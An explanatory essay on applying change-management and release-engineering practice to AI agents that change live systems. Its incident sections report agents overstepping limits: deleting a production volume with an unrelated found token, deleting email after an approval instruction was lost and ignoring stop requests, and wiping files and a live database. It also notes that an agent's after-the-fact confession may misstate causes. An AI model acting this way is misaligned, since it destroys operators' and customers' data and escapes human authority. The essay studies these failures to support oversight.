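# Applying Change-Management and Release-Engineering Practice to the Conduct of a Single AI Agent

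## Change management, release engineering and the software agent

Change management is the practice of controlling who may alter a working computer system, when, and after what checks. Release engineering is the related practice of building software and getting new versions onto the machines that run it. Both developed around people. An engineer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and a deployment system applies it to a few machines and then to the rest. Increasingly, though, the change is made by a software agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. It can edit files, run commands, update database records and restart servers.

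A change here means any act that alters a running system, its data, its configuration or its access rights. Examples include editing one line of a settings file and giving a colleague access to a folder.

### Why organisations control changes

Working systems tend to break when people change them. The best-known figure comes from Google's *Introduction* to its 2016 book on running large services, which attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The chapter does not explain how Google counted. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives slightly more detail, drawing on thousands of postmortems (the written reviews engineers produce after an outage) from 2010 to 2017. Installing a new version of a program triggered 37% of the outages, sending out new configuration triggered 31%, and hardware accounted for 2%. The first two add up to 68%, so the 70% figure probably reflects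 a real pattern, at least at Google in those years.

It is less clear whether Google's finding that changes trigger 70% of outages holds elsewhere. Researchers still cite it, including Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Change*, a study of the Dutch bank ING. *Incidents*, an undated essay on outages at another large enterprise, attributes about a third of the damage to changes, but it measures impact, whereas Google counts triggers. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, cite industry reports that rank configuration and deployment changes as the largest single category of outage triggers across cloud providers.

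The most recent survey evidence is more mixed. For *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), the Uptime Institute, a research and advisory body, asked data-centre operators to name up to three common causes of their outages. For network outages, the top answer was a failure of configuration or change management, named by 41%, down nine points from the year before. For outages of systems and software, 51% named it, just behind faults in firmware or software at 53%. These are shares of respondents, not of outages, and the groups are small (122 and 74 people). For outages of the data centre itself, the leading cause is electrical power. It is also hard to separate bad changes from bad programs, since a software fault often arrives with an update. Overall, the evidence suggests that changes are among the top causes of software failures, and they may well be the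 largest cause at companies that ship new code all day. Nobody seems to have a good current figure for the industry as a whole.

Most changes do no harm. Kapel and colleagues matched a year of production changes at ING, 175,000 in all, against incidents of the two highest priorities and found that about 2.4% of the changes had triggered one. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of code changes sent to production at Amazon's video service led to an incident serious enough for a formal review. The ING changes had already passed an approval stage, so their low incident rate cannot show that approval is unnecessary.

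If changes fail independently at ING's low rate, twenty in a row will all succeed about 62% of the time, and a hundred about 9%. (These figures are calculated from one bank's average and don't measure any agent's failure rate.) Anyone who skips the checks will therefore usually get away with it for a while, and a clean record over a few dozen tasks is weak evidence of safe conduct.

### Where the two traditions come from

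Formal change management belongs to IT service management, the discipline of running computing as a service to the rest of an organisation. Its standard handbook is ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library. A British government body, the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency, started ITIL in the mid-1980s, according to the University of Utah's *ITIL 4 history, guiding principles, and best practices*. IBM's *What is the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL)?* dates the first edition to 1989. IBM had published its own change-control scheme by 1980, so ITIL recorded at least some practices that large computing departments already used.

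The framework is now in its fifth version, announced in January 2026, and calls the practice "change enablement". The practice consists of assessing risk, authorising changes and keeping a schedule of them, according to the glossary definition reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*. Its stated aim is to have as many successful changes as possible, rather than few changes.

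At the bank ING, for example, an engineer logs a change as a ticket. The team then estimates how likely the change is to fail and how much damage a failure would do, and notes which other teams depend on the system. An approval group judges whether the change is ready, and the product owner accepts the risk. A change without approval does not go ahead. The team implements an approved change within an agreed time window, checks that it works, and has a plan for undoing it if it does not. Part of this process is a legal duty under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in 2025 and requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify their changes in a controlled manner.

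Release engineering took its present form at companies that run very large services and change them continuously. Google's version of the wider discipline is site reliability engineering, which began in 2003 when Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, joined the company to run a "production team" of seven and organised operations as a software problem. His chapter criticises the older arrangement, in which operations staff, who had to answer for outages, kept adding launch reviews. Developers responded with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which the reviews did not cover. Google addressed this by automating progressive rollouts, fast and accurate problem detection, and safe rollbacks.

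This practice reflects the view that testing alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, writes that the company had come to assume any new release may contain bugs, because some appear only when real users arrive. KL and colleagues make the same point about Meta, where every code and configuration change has to pass automatic health checks as it rolls out. The checks can compare machines with and without the change on measures such as error rates and processor load. If the changed machines look worse, most deployment systems there restore the old version, and some pause and call an engineer.

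In the ITIL tradition, someone judges a change before it goes ahead, while in release engineering the change starts on a small scale and is stopped if measurements show a problem. In practice, organisations mix the two approaches. ING combines ITIL with agile methods, and Prime Video's engineers deploy code constantly, but the company halts all deployments around big live broadcasts.

### Five practices

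Five practices from these traditions matter most for an agent.

Change approval means that someone with authority over a system consents to a specified change before anyone makes it. The consent covers only that change.

A staged rollout applies a change to successively larger parts of a system, with a check between stages. The small first part, where faults should show first, is called the canary. Each stage is followed by an observation period ("bake time" at Meta), which gives slow faults time to appear.

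A freeze window is a period in which the organisation forbids changes, with stated exceptions. Kurup and colleagues write that freezes delay features, cause changes to pile up until the freeze ends, and make urgent fixes require special handling.

The blast radius of a change is everything it could damage if it went wrong. Limiting it means arranging the work so that a mistake can damage less.

A two-person rule requires two separate, authorised parties to agree before an act can happen.

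Most of these practices depend on rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. A canary, for example, is of limited use to someone who cannot undo the faulty change it reveals. Some of the practices also depend on a second party with its own judgement, which an agent working alone cannot supply.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop. A person writes a task, such as "the checkout page has become slow, find out why and fix it". The model produces text, which may include a tool call (a request, in a fixed format, to run a command or query a database). A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model takes as input. The model then uses the result to produce its next step, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished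 or the program reaches a limit.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud systems, gives a similar example. A service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent fetches the list of recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible explanations, and proposes a remedy such as switching off the new feature. The agent has only read data up to that point, but switching off the feature is a write, and Bilal and colleagues would send any write through policy checks and a canary before it reaches the whole service.

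Many agents run with far fewer safeguards. A developer may start one in a terminal, where it inherits the developer's logins, and leave it unattended. Its commands then reach the database under the developer's name and with the developer's permissions. Some of the safety of operations work used to come from a sensible person pausing before pressing Enter, and an unattended agent runs without that check.

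There is little research on agents with this kind of power. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 systems that use language models for operations in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. Fourteen were copilots, which advise while a human acts, and six could investigate but not change anything. Only two could make changes, both within tight restrictions, and neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. The count understates what agents do in practice, because the survey leaves out most work on general coding agents, which can change a great deal when they have command-line access.

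### How training shapes what an agent does

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it is likely to produce next. Training adjusts these weights, and two training methods matter for conduct.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations of an agent behaving as they want. Each demonstration is a trajectory, the full record of a task, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The developers then adjust the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each of the agent's actions, given the record up to that point. The model conditions on the tool results but is not trained to produce them. If the demonstrations show an agent saving a copy of a database table before altering it, the trained model becomes more likely to do the same, and the developers hope it will also do so with tables that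 were not in the demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task. A grader, which may be a test program, a person or another model, scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the right behaviour in advance, but the score has to reward it. If the score records only whether the task got done, an attempt that altered the table without first copying it scores the same as a careful one. If extra steps are penalised, the attempt that skipped the copy scores higher.

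### Three places where a norm can live

Suppose an organisation has a rule that nobody alters the payroll database in the last two days of the month. It can put the rule in a gate, a mechanism outside the model that blocks an action or holds it for approval, so that the database rejects the write whoever sends it. It can also put the rule in an instruction, a sentence in the agent's context. Or the rule can be a habit in the weights, where training has made the agent likely to check for a freeze before touching a production database, without any mention of payroll.

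A gate works however the model behaves, provided that the agent cannot get round it, but it covers only what its builders foresaw. Google's developers meant no harm, but their flag flips fell outside that coverage. An instruction is easy to write and change, but it reaches only the agents that receive it, and they may not follow it. People don't always follow rules either. When Donnellan and colleagues asked how human error had contributed to outages, 59% of 199 respondents said that staff had failed to follow procedures, which was the most common answer. A habit stays with the model wherever it is used, including in small organisations that have built no gates and written no instructions. However, it is the hardest of the three to inspect, and it only makes good conduct probable.

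Of these, the operations tradition clearly prefers gates. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises that after an incident one cannot "fix" the people and must fix their environment instead, for example by validating operational decisions automatically. Bilal and colleagues build the same preference into their notation, which defines each level of an agent's autonomy by the tools it may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it cannot bypass, but not by the model's own habits.

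But part of Google's reasoning does not apply to agents. Developers can change a model in ways that no employer can change an engineer, then copy the changed model everywhere it runs. Whether such changes are dependable enough to rely on is an empirical question, but the possibility alone makes habit a more serious option for agents than it was for staff.

### Changing an agent, and an agent that makes changes

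The vocabulary of this field is ambiguous, and agents have made it more so. Even before them, "change management" had two meanings, as Google's *Organizational Change Management in SRE* notes: helping an organisation through a reorganisation, and controlling alterations to systems. Only the second is relevant here.

A company that offers an agent will eventually change the agent itself, by rewording its prompt, adding a tool or moving to a newer model. AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends classifying each such change by its technical scope and business impact, and setting the amount of review accordingly. A careful company might also use a staged rollout with a canary, giving the new version to 1% of its customers first and watching for complaints.

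This section covers an agent that makes changes to something else. An agent asked to install a new configuration on two hundred servers can install it on all of them at once, or it can install it on one, wait, read the error logs, and go on to ten. A company releasing a new version of the agent uses the same terms, but in that release the agent is being tested and engineers decide when to stop. When the agent is updating the servers, it decides whether to stop after the first one, unless somebody has built a gate.

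## What each practice does, and which parts need another person

An agent can imitate a canary release by updating one server out of two hundred and then pausing, but if it never reads the error logs, the pause only causes delay. It therefore helps to ask what each practice achieves when people follow it before asking which ones an agent can follow.

### Six functions

A canary provides information about a change before full commitment and limits how much can break at once. An observation period gives faults time to appear and someone time to react. A saved copy of the old configuration makes it possible to revert the change. A reviewer judges the change independently and may be right where its author is wrong. The system's owner has the authority to accept the risk for the organisation and is accountable for it.

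Set against these six functions, the five practices look roughly like this:

| Practice | Information | Limited exposure | Time | Way back | Independent judgement | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change approval | Some | Some | – | – | Main | Main |
| Staged rollout | Main | Main | Main | Some | – | Some |
| Freeze window | – | Main | Some | – | – | Main |
| Limiting blast radius | – | Main | – | Some | – | – |
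| Two-person rule | – | – | Some | – | Main | Main |

The grades are judgements, and a bank's change manager might fill in some cells differently. Approval can add some information because the approver may know of a clash the author missed. A staged rollout helps keep a way back because the untouched machines still hold the old version. It also depends on some authority. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for every canary to have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop.

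Testing any practice then means listing its functions, identifying which ones the agent can perform under its real operating conditions, and finding out who will perform the rest.

### The carry-over argument

A general argument about agents follows from these functions:

1. A practice is worth following for its functions, not for its form.
2. Whoever makes a change can gain information, limit exposure, buy time and keep a way back.
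3. By definition, nobody can supply an independent judgement of their own change, or grant themselves authority that they lack.
4. So a practice that rests on the functions in premise 2 carries over to an agent whole, and a practice that rests on judgement or authority becomes a duty to stop and ask.

The argument is mostly sound, though each step needs some repair.

### Following the purpose of a rule

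An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, supports the first premise and also shows its danger. In 2026 a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the founder later confirmed the data had been recovered.

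The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The purpose of this rule plainly extended to deleting a cloud volume, but its wording did not cover that because it is not a git command.

But an agent that reasons from the purposes of rules can also use them to excuse itself from a rule. It may conclude that a freeze exists because staff are on holiday, and that its own small change needs no staff. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, in which case the exposure would have been small. (A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced the action, but people often reason this way too.) It is therefore safer for an agent to use a rule's purpose to extend the rule to cases the wording missed than to justify exemptions, which it should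 leave to the people who own the rule. Following the usual form also has some value of its own, because a colleague who finds a ticket in the usual place knows that a change is under way.

### What an agent can do alone

The PocketOS case also supports the second premise. The agent could have read Railway's documentation and checked whether staging and production shared the volume. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), recommends more generally that an agent treat what it believes about a system as a hypothesis and test it with small actions before taking consequential ones. None of this requires a second party. However, agents differ from human operators in several ways that make the four functions harder to perform.

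An engineer who changes a server on Monday is usually still around when its memory fills up on Tuesday, but an agent whose session has ended will not check the server again unless someone or something starts a new one.

Even within a session, a model receives text and has no direct sense of elapsed time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks. The median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o, while two small open models tended to guess too low. When asked afterwards how long tasks had taken, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for eight-second tasks but 30 seconds for ten-minute jobs that used tools. An agent that overestimates elapsed time would cut an observation period short. These models are no longer current, but newer ones probably also need help tracking time, because the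 information is missing as a result of how language models run.

An agent can measure elapsed time by running a command that prints the time and comparing two readings. Garikaparthi doubts that timestamps solve the wider problem of planning, but timing a thirty-minute observation period is much simpler. Getting the agent to act on the elapsed time is harder. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents' decisions to call tools often don't fit the time that has passed. But in *Learning to Wait* (2025), agents learned from feedback to time their waits in a simulated environment with random delays, though results varied by model and the experiment involved no real servers. For faults that appear after the session, the agent still needs a scheduler to restart it, or a person who receives a note of what to watch, until when, and how to undo the change.

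Memory is a more serious problem, because a new session starts with no knowledge of the last change unless a record of it reaches the context. In a long session the context fills up, and the surrounding program replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Summer Yue told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest deletions from her email but "don't action until I tell you to". In remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she says that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox triggered compaction, the instruction was lost, and the agent began clearing out her mail.

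Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in just two of those. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, so losing the instruction explains much, but not all, of the failure.

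Stronger models do better, though unevenly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which compaction lost 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions on how to work and 36.8% of their limits on what to touch. Freezes and conditions of approval fall into the last two groups. An agent can often recover the goal of its task from the files it has written, but an instruction such as "leave the billing tables alone" may exist only in the conversation.

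This too has a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues kept a separate list of constraints and added it to each summary, which raised retention from an average of 17% to over 90%. An agent can do something similar by recording the limits of its task and each change it makes in a file that it rereads before every write.

Speed also weakens the functions, because a person typing commands one by one leaves time for a colleague to object, and an agent may not. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., three of them telling the agent to stop, and it carried on. At PocketOS there was no time even to object. A person who only watches therefore adds little protection, so the agent has to pause deliberately at points where someone can still intervene.

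The last difference is the number of agents that may be working at once. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes the AWS team behind the coding tool Kiro, and its title suggests the ratio of agents to engineers. If fifty agents each confine a change to four of two hundred servers, they can still change all two hundred within the same minute. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once. Each agent can limit the exposure from its own work, but only a shared schedule or a common limit can control the total, and no single agent can supply either.

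So the second premise holds for one agent's own changes, provided the agent has a clock, a durable record and some way to resume. Without those, it may know what a careful operator would do and still be unable to do it.

### Judgement and authority

The third premise is true by definition, but people still disagree about what counts as authority. In December 2025, part of AWS's cost-reporting service went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let the Kiro agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The report adds that the agent had its operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve the change. Amazon blamed user error. Its statement, quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding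 review gap*, attributed the outage to a misconfigured role that could have caused trouble with any tool.

These accounts differ over blame but agree that the permissions allowed more than they should have. The same was true at PocketOS, where the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. In both cases, the fact that the system would accept the action did not mean that anyone with authority had consented to it.

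An agent cannot close that gap by being careful. Zhao and colleagues write that further observation can reduce a model's uncertainty but cannot relax the limits on its permissions. Even if an agent were 99% sure that deleting an old customer table is harmless, the decision would still belong to the table's owner.

Accountability is part of the reason. An approver who signs for a change accepts the risk and may face consequences for a bad decision. That gives her a motive for care and gives the organisation someone to question. An agent has no career at stake. The PocketOS agent produced a fluent confession, but confessing does not change the model's weights, so the next session starts from the same place. Developers can correct a model by training it, but that usually happens much later. Until then, accountability has to rest with people. Amazon took this view after a run of incidents that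 an internal briefing linked to AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes.

Independence is more a matter of degree. An agent that rereads its plan in a fresh session may catch a slip, and a canary's error rate is independent in that the agent did not write it. But the agent still interprets that evidence. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang and colleagues point out that some faults, such as reasoning in a loop, originate in the process that does the regulating, so feedback from the environment cannot correct them. They want agents to monitor their own reasoning as well. That seems worthwhile, though it is hard to see how a check that shares the reasoning's blind spot would find the fault.

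### When the agent has to ask

The argument's conclusion needs two changes. First, it should sort the functions within each practice rather than whole practices, because the table shows that most practices have some functions that carry over to a single agent and others that don't. For example, an agent can follow a freeze by itself, but it cannot grant itself an exception.

Second, people can give authority in advance, so the agent does not always have to ask just before it acts. At the highest of Zhao and colleagues' five levels of authority, a person sets the policy and reviews exceptions, and the agent carries out reversible actions that the policy already permits. One level down, a person authorises each action. The agent therefore needs consent that covers the change, and must stop and ask if it lacks that consent. Bilal and colleagues separate the power to propose a change from the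 power to execute it, so an agent without consent can still prepare the change and leave it for someone to apply.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an AWS team's account of its own product, describes how this can work. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and within 14 minutes an agent had ruled out the competing explanations and written a recommendation. The engineer on call read it and gave a decision in one sentence. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so it does most of its work without anyone's consent. The account leaves one difficulty unresolved. An engineer who reads only the agent's brief has the authority to decide, but she has seen only the evidence the agent selected, so her judgement is less independent than it looks.

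Asking also takes up too much of people's time when many agents do it. If fifty agents each ask the same engineer one question an hour, she gets a question every 72 seconds on average and will soon start approving things without reading them.

### Steps an agent may not need

Some steps in human practice exist because people get tired, bored or distracted. A team may forbid risky work at the end of a long shift, or have an engineer read a command aloud before running it. An agent does not get tired, so it might be able to skip such steps.

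An agent could probably skip some rules that exist because of human limits. A cap on hours worked, for example, has no obvious use for a program. But many of these rules serve more than one purpose. A ban on changes at three in the morning prevents mistakes by tired engineers, and it also avoids breaking things when nobody is awake to repair them. Checklists guard against forgetting, and agents forget too, though for different reasons. The organisation should therefore decide which rules to drop, after finding out what else they do, rather than leave an agent to exempt itself in the middle of a task.

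An agent doesn't get bored, which can also justify stricter practice. People roll out a change in three stages because ten would be tedious, and they skip the backup when they are fairly sure they won't need it. An agent can save the old value before every write and check the result afterward, though this uses some computing and slows the job.

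## Blast radius and reversibility: what a change can reach and whether it can be undone

How much care a change deserves depends partly on how far it can reach and whether anyone can undo it. Saving the old value before each write takes almost no time or storage when the write changes one line of a file, but a good deal of both when it changes ten million rows.

The blast radius of a change is everything it could damage, including things nobody meant to touch, such as a program that reads the altered file. Engineers also use the term for the extent of an outage that has already happened, as Anand and Lunney do in the Google article *Avoid global outages by partitioning cloud applications to reduce blast radius* (2025). An agent needs the first sense because it has to judge what a change could damage before making it.

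A change is reversible if some sequence of further actions returns the system to its earlier state. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, defines this precisely for actions with uncertain results. A plan strongly reverts an action if, whichever state the action produces, following the plan can end only in the original state and never leads to a point from which that state cannot be reached. An undo procedure that works only when the change went as expected does not meet this definition.

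Planning researchers call a reversal uniform when one plan works from every starting state. Toggling a switch is uniformly reversible, since toggling it again works whatever position it started in. Overwriting a price with £10 is not, because the command that restores the old price depends on what that price was, and the database may no longer hold it. Prior-state capture preserves this information by saving what a change will overwrite, before making the change, in a form that someone can restore.

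A program can also rewind the agent by cutting the later text out of its context, but this doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore separates rewinding the agent from undoing its actions. It also defines compensable actions, which can't be exactly reversed but can be followed by another action that produces an acceptable state. A payment, for example, can be refunded. Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, including systems that restore just the agent's own memory.

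### Likelihood and severity are separate questions

Likelihood is the chance that a change goes wrong, and severity is how much harm follows if it does. Blast radius and reversibility both affect severity but are distinct from it, and each can vary independently of the other.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Editing one line of a settings file when Git holds the old version | Deleting the only copy of one customer's signed contract |
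| Wide | Turning off a feature for every user, with a switch that turns it back on | Emailing a confidential price list to every customer |

Any of these four cells can contain both trivial and terrible changes. Deleting the only copy of an empty scratch file is irreversible but harmless. If a configuration change disables a hospital's alarm system for ten minutes, the hospital can restore the configuration exactly, but a patient may have died in the meantime.

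Keeping the four properties apart is useful in practice because an agent can often check reach and reversibility directly, for example by listing the files a command would match or reading how the provider keeps backups, but can usually only estimate likelihood. That estimate depends on the agent's understanding of the system, so an agent that has mistaken production for staging will also rate the danger as low.

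### How organisations limit reach

Large operators design their systems to limit how far a careless change can spread. One method is to divide a service into cells. Each cell is a complete, independent copy of the service that handles some of the customers and shares no data with the other cells. A thin routing layer sends each request to the right cell, using a key such as the customer's ID. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship, and gives the example of ten cells handling 100 requests, where the failure of one cell leaves 90% of the requests unaffected. Dividing a service doesn't have to add machines, since a service with 30 servers can group those same servers into cells.

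Google's office applications use a similar scheme, in which the team divides applications into isolated partitions and changes one partition at a time. Anand and Lunney describe an earlier incident in which their team moved a copy of Google Docs to a new data centre to gain capacity. The data transfer overloaded an index that the whole service relied on, so some users could not create documents. The team had also found that canaries alone were not enough, because some changes that ran on only a few servers had corrupted data that every server used.

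The blast radius of a change includes more than the machines that run the new version. Suppose an agent updates one server out of two hundred, and that server writes to a database that the other 199 read. The change can reach all of them, so the agent would be wrong to consider it small just because it updated only one server.

Partitions have drawbacks too. Each has less spare capacity to absorb a crash, and some data is hard to divide (in Google Chat, people belong to many rooms, each with many members). Anand and Lunney admit that the benefit is hard to measure. Global outages are rare, so a long stretch without one may be luck, although they believe several outages would have become global without the partitions.

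Separating staging from production applies the same idea to different kinds of work. It helps only if the two environments share no storage or credentials, since an agent in staging that holds a production password can damage production.

Credentials therefore need limits as well. Google's guidance on designing resilient systems recommends running different jobs under different roles, each with its own credentials, because whoever takes over one job can do everything its role allows. A service that handles photos and a service that handles text chats should have separate roles even when one team runs both. The guidance also recommends limiting roles by location and regularly checking that operations across these boundaries fail. It is mainly about defending against attackers, but the same limits also restrict what an agent can do by mistake.

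Google also gives automatic systems a change budget. A system may make policy changes up to a set amount, after which a person has to raise the limit or choose another response. An agent's tools could enforce a similar limit on the number of records it may alter in one task.

### The PocketOS deletion

Several of these limits were missing on Friday 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes car rental software. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published one of the two main accounts, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day, when he still believed three months of data were gone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider, wrote the other, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the data had been recovered. Both men had a stake in the story, since Crane had contacted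 lawyers and Railway was defending its product.

According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used the web-domain token it had found to send Railway a single request to delete the storage volume, and Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with the production data, and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the offices reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

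Recovery was possible. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane says the company had recovered the data. Some press accounts, including Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), had already described the loss as permanent.

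Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the request immediately deleted a production volume. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions made through its API, and it now also delays deletion of the backups.

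The two accounts differ on the token and the backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, whereas Abdelwahab lists types limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane claims the backups were gone, while Abdelwahab says only that the deletion made them look unavailable on the website, a difference that had no practical effect for Crane on Saturday morning.

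Whether the deletion was reversible depends on who was trying to reverse it, and when. Neither the agent nor Crane could restore the volume. Railway could, but only days later, after the offices had dealt with a Saturday's customers without their records.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Much of the story's fame comes from the agent's written confession, which listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the details because the chatbot reported some of them itself.

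That caution is right, because a model answers "why did you do that?" like any other question, by producing text that is likely given its context. In this case the context contained the safety rules, the deletion command and a question about what had gone wrong, so an articulate account of broken rules was a likely continuation whether or not it matched the computation that produced the command. The context contains no record of the cause, except for any reasoning the model wrote down at the time.

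The agent said in its confession that it had not read Railway's documentation before acting, and the log of its tool calls would show whether that is true. It also said that it had guessed, which is a claim about a cause that only text from before the deletion could support. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because Crane published the command and the confession but not the full trajectory. The staging task, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose also rest mainly on his account, though nothing in Railway's version contradicts them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

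### When the visible target is not the real one

At PocketOS, the agent apparently deleted the volume it meant to delete but was wrong about what the volume contained. In a case from September 2026, the agent deleted files in the wrong location. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. The environment's folders contained Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) puts the damage at 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The deletion also ruined the project's Git repository, so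 the developer lost the file history that should have made recovery easy. Both reports trace back to one Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the figures are unconfirmed.

The agent needed to query Windows for each entry's real target. Reading the command would not have revealed the problem, because the path in it was a test folder.

A parameter can also hide a command's target. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that relies partly on a Reddit post, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase, in July 2026 and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, to run a command that compares two versions of that structure. The command can take the address of a "shadow database", a disposable database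 that Prisma empties and rebuilds to make the comparison. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead.

Prisma emptied the database. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that did not include them. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other copies, but the site still needed rebuilding.

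The Prisma command has "diff" in its name, and people usually expect a diff to be read-only. An agent that judged commands' safety by their names would have wrongly classified this one as safe.

After its mistake, the agent in the Supabase case stopped, wrote that it had to check for damage, and told the developer what had happened. Abdelwahab, by contrast, writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse. One anecdote isn't enough to show how agents usually behave after an error, but it does show that an agent can stop.

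People and ordinary automation make the same kind of mistake. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes how a Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack was part of Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of data close to users, and a bug in the query selected every machine in that network. Users had slow service, Google's internal network became congested, and the cleanup took two days. The change had a very large blast radius, but Google could recover from it.

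### What an agent can do before a change

An agent can find most of these errors in advance. Suppose someone asks it to delete the old test accounts from a customer database.

The agent should first identify the environment. A variable named STAGING_DB is weak evidence, because it may contain the wrong address. The agent can query the database for its name and host, compare these with the project's documentation, and look for signs of real use, such as orders from the past hour. For a storage volume, the agent also has to find out which environments use it.

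The agent next turns the description into a concrete list. "Test accounts" might become a search for every email address that contains "test", which would also match a customer called Testa. The agent can run the search as a read-only query, inspect the results and save the account numbers. It should then delete by number, because a second search might match accounts that weren't in the first results. With files, it expands any wildcard (a pattern such as *.log that stands for many names) and resolves every link to its real location. The list also has to include knock-on effects, since some databases delete a customer's orders along with the account.

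Then it counts the list. If the person mentioned a few dozen accounts and the search returns 41,000, something is wrong, even if the agent cannot yet see what. A count would have shown Google's engineer that the query had selected far more than one rack. The check works best when the agent writes down the expected number first, so that it cannot rationalize whatever number comes back.

The agent should use only the credentials someone gave it for this task. A token from an unrelated file may well work, but its owner created it for another purpose, and the agent has no way to know what it can reach. If the task's own credential fails, the agent can report the failure and carry on with work that does not need it.

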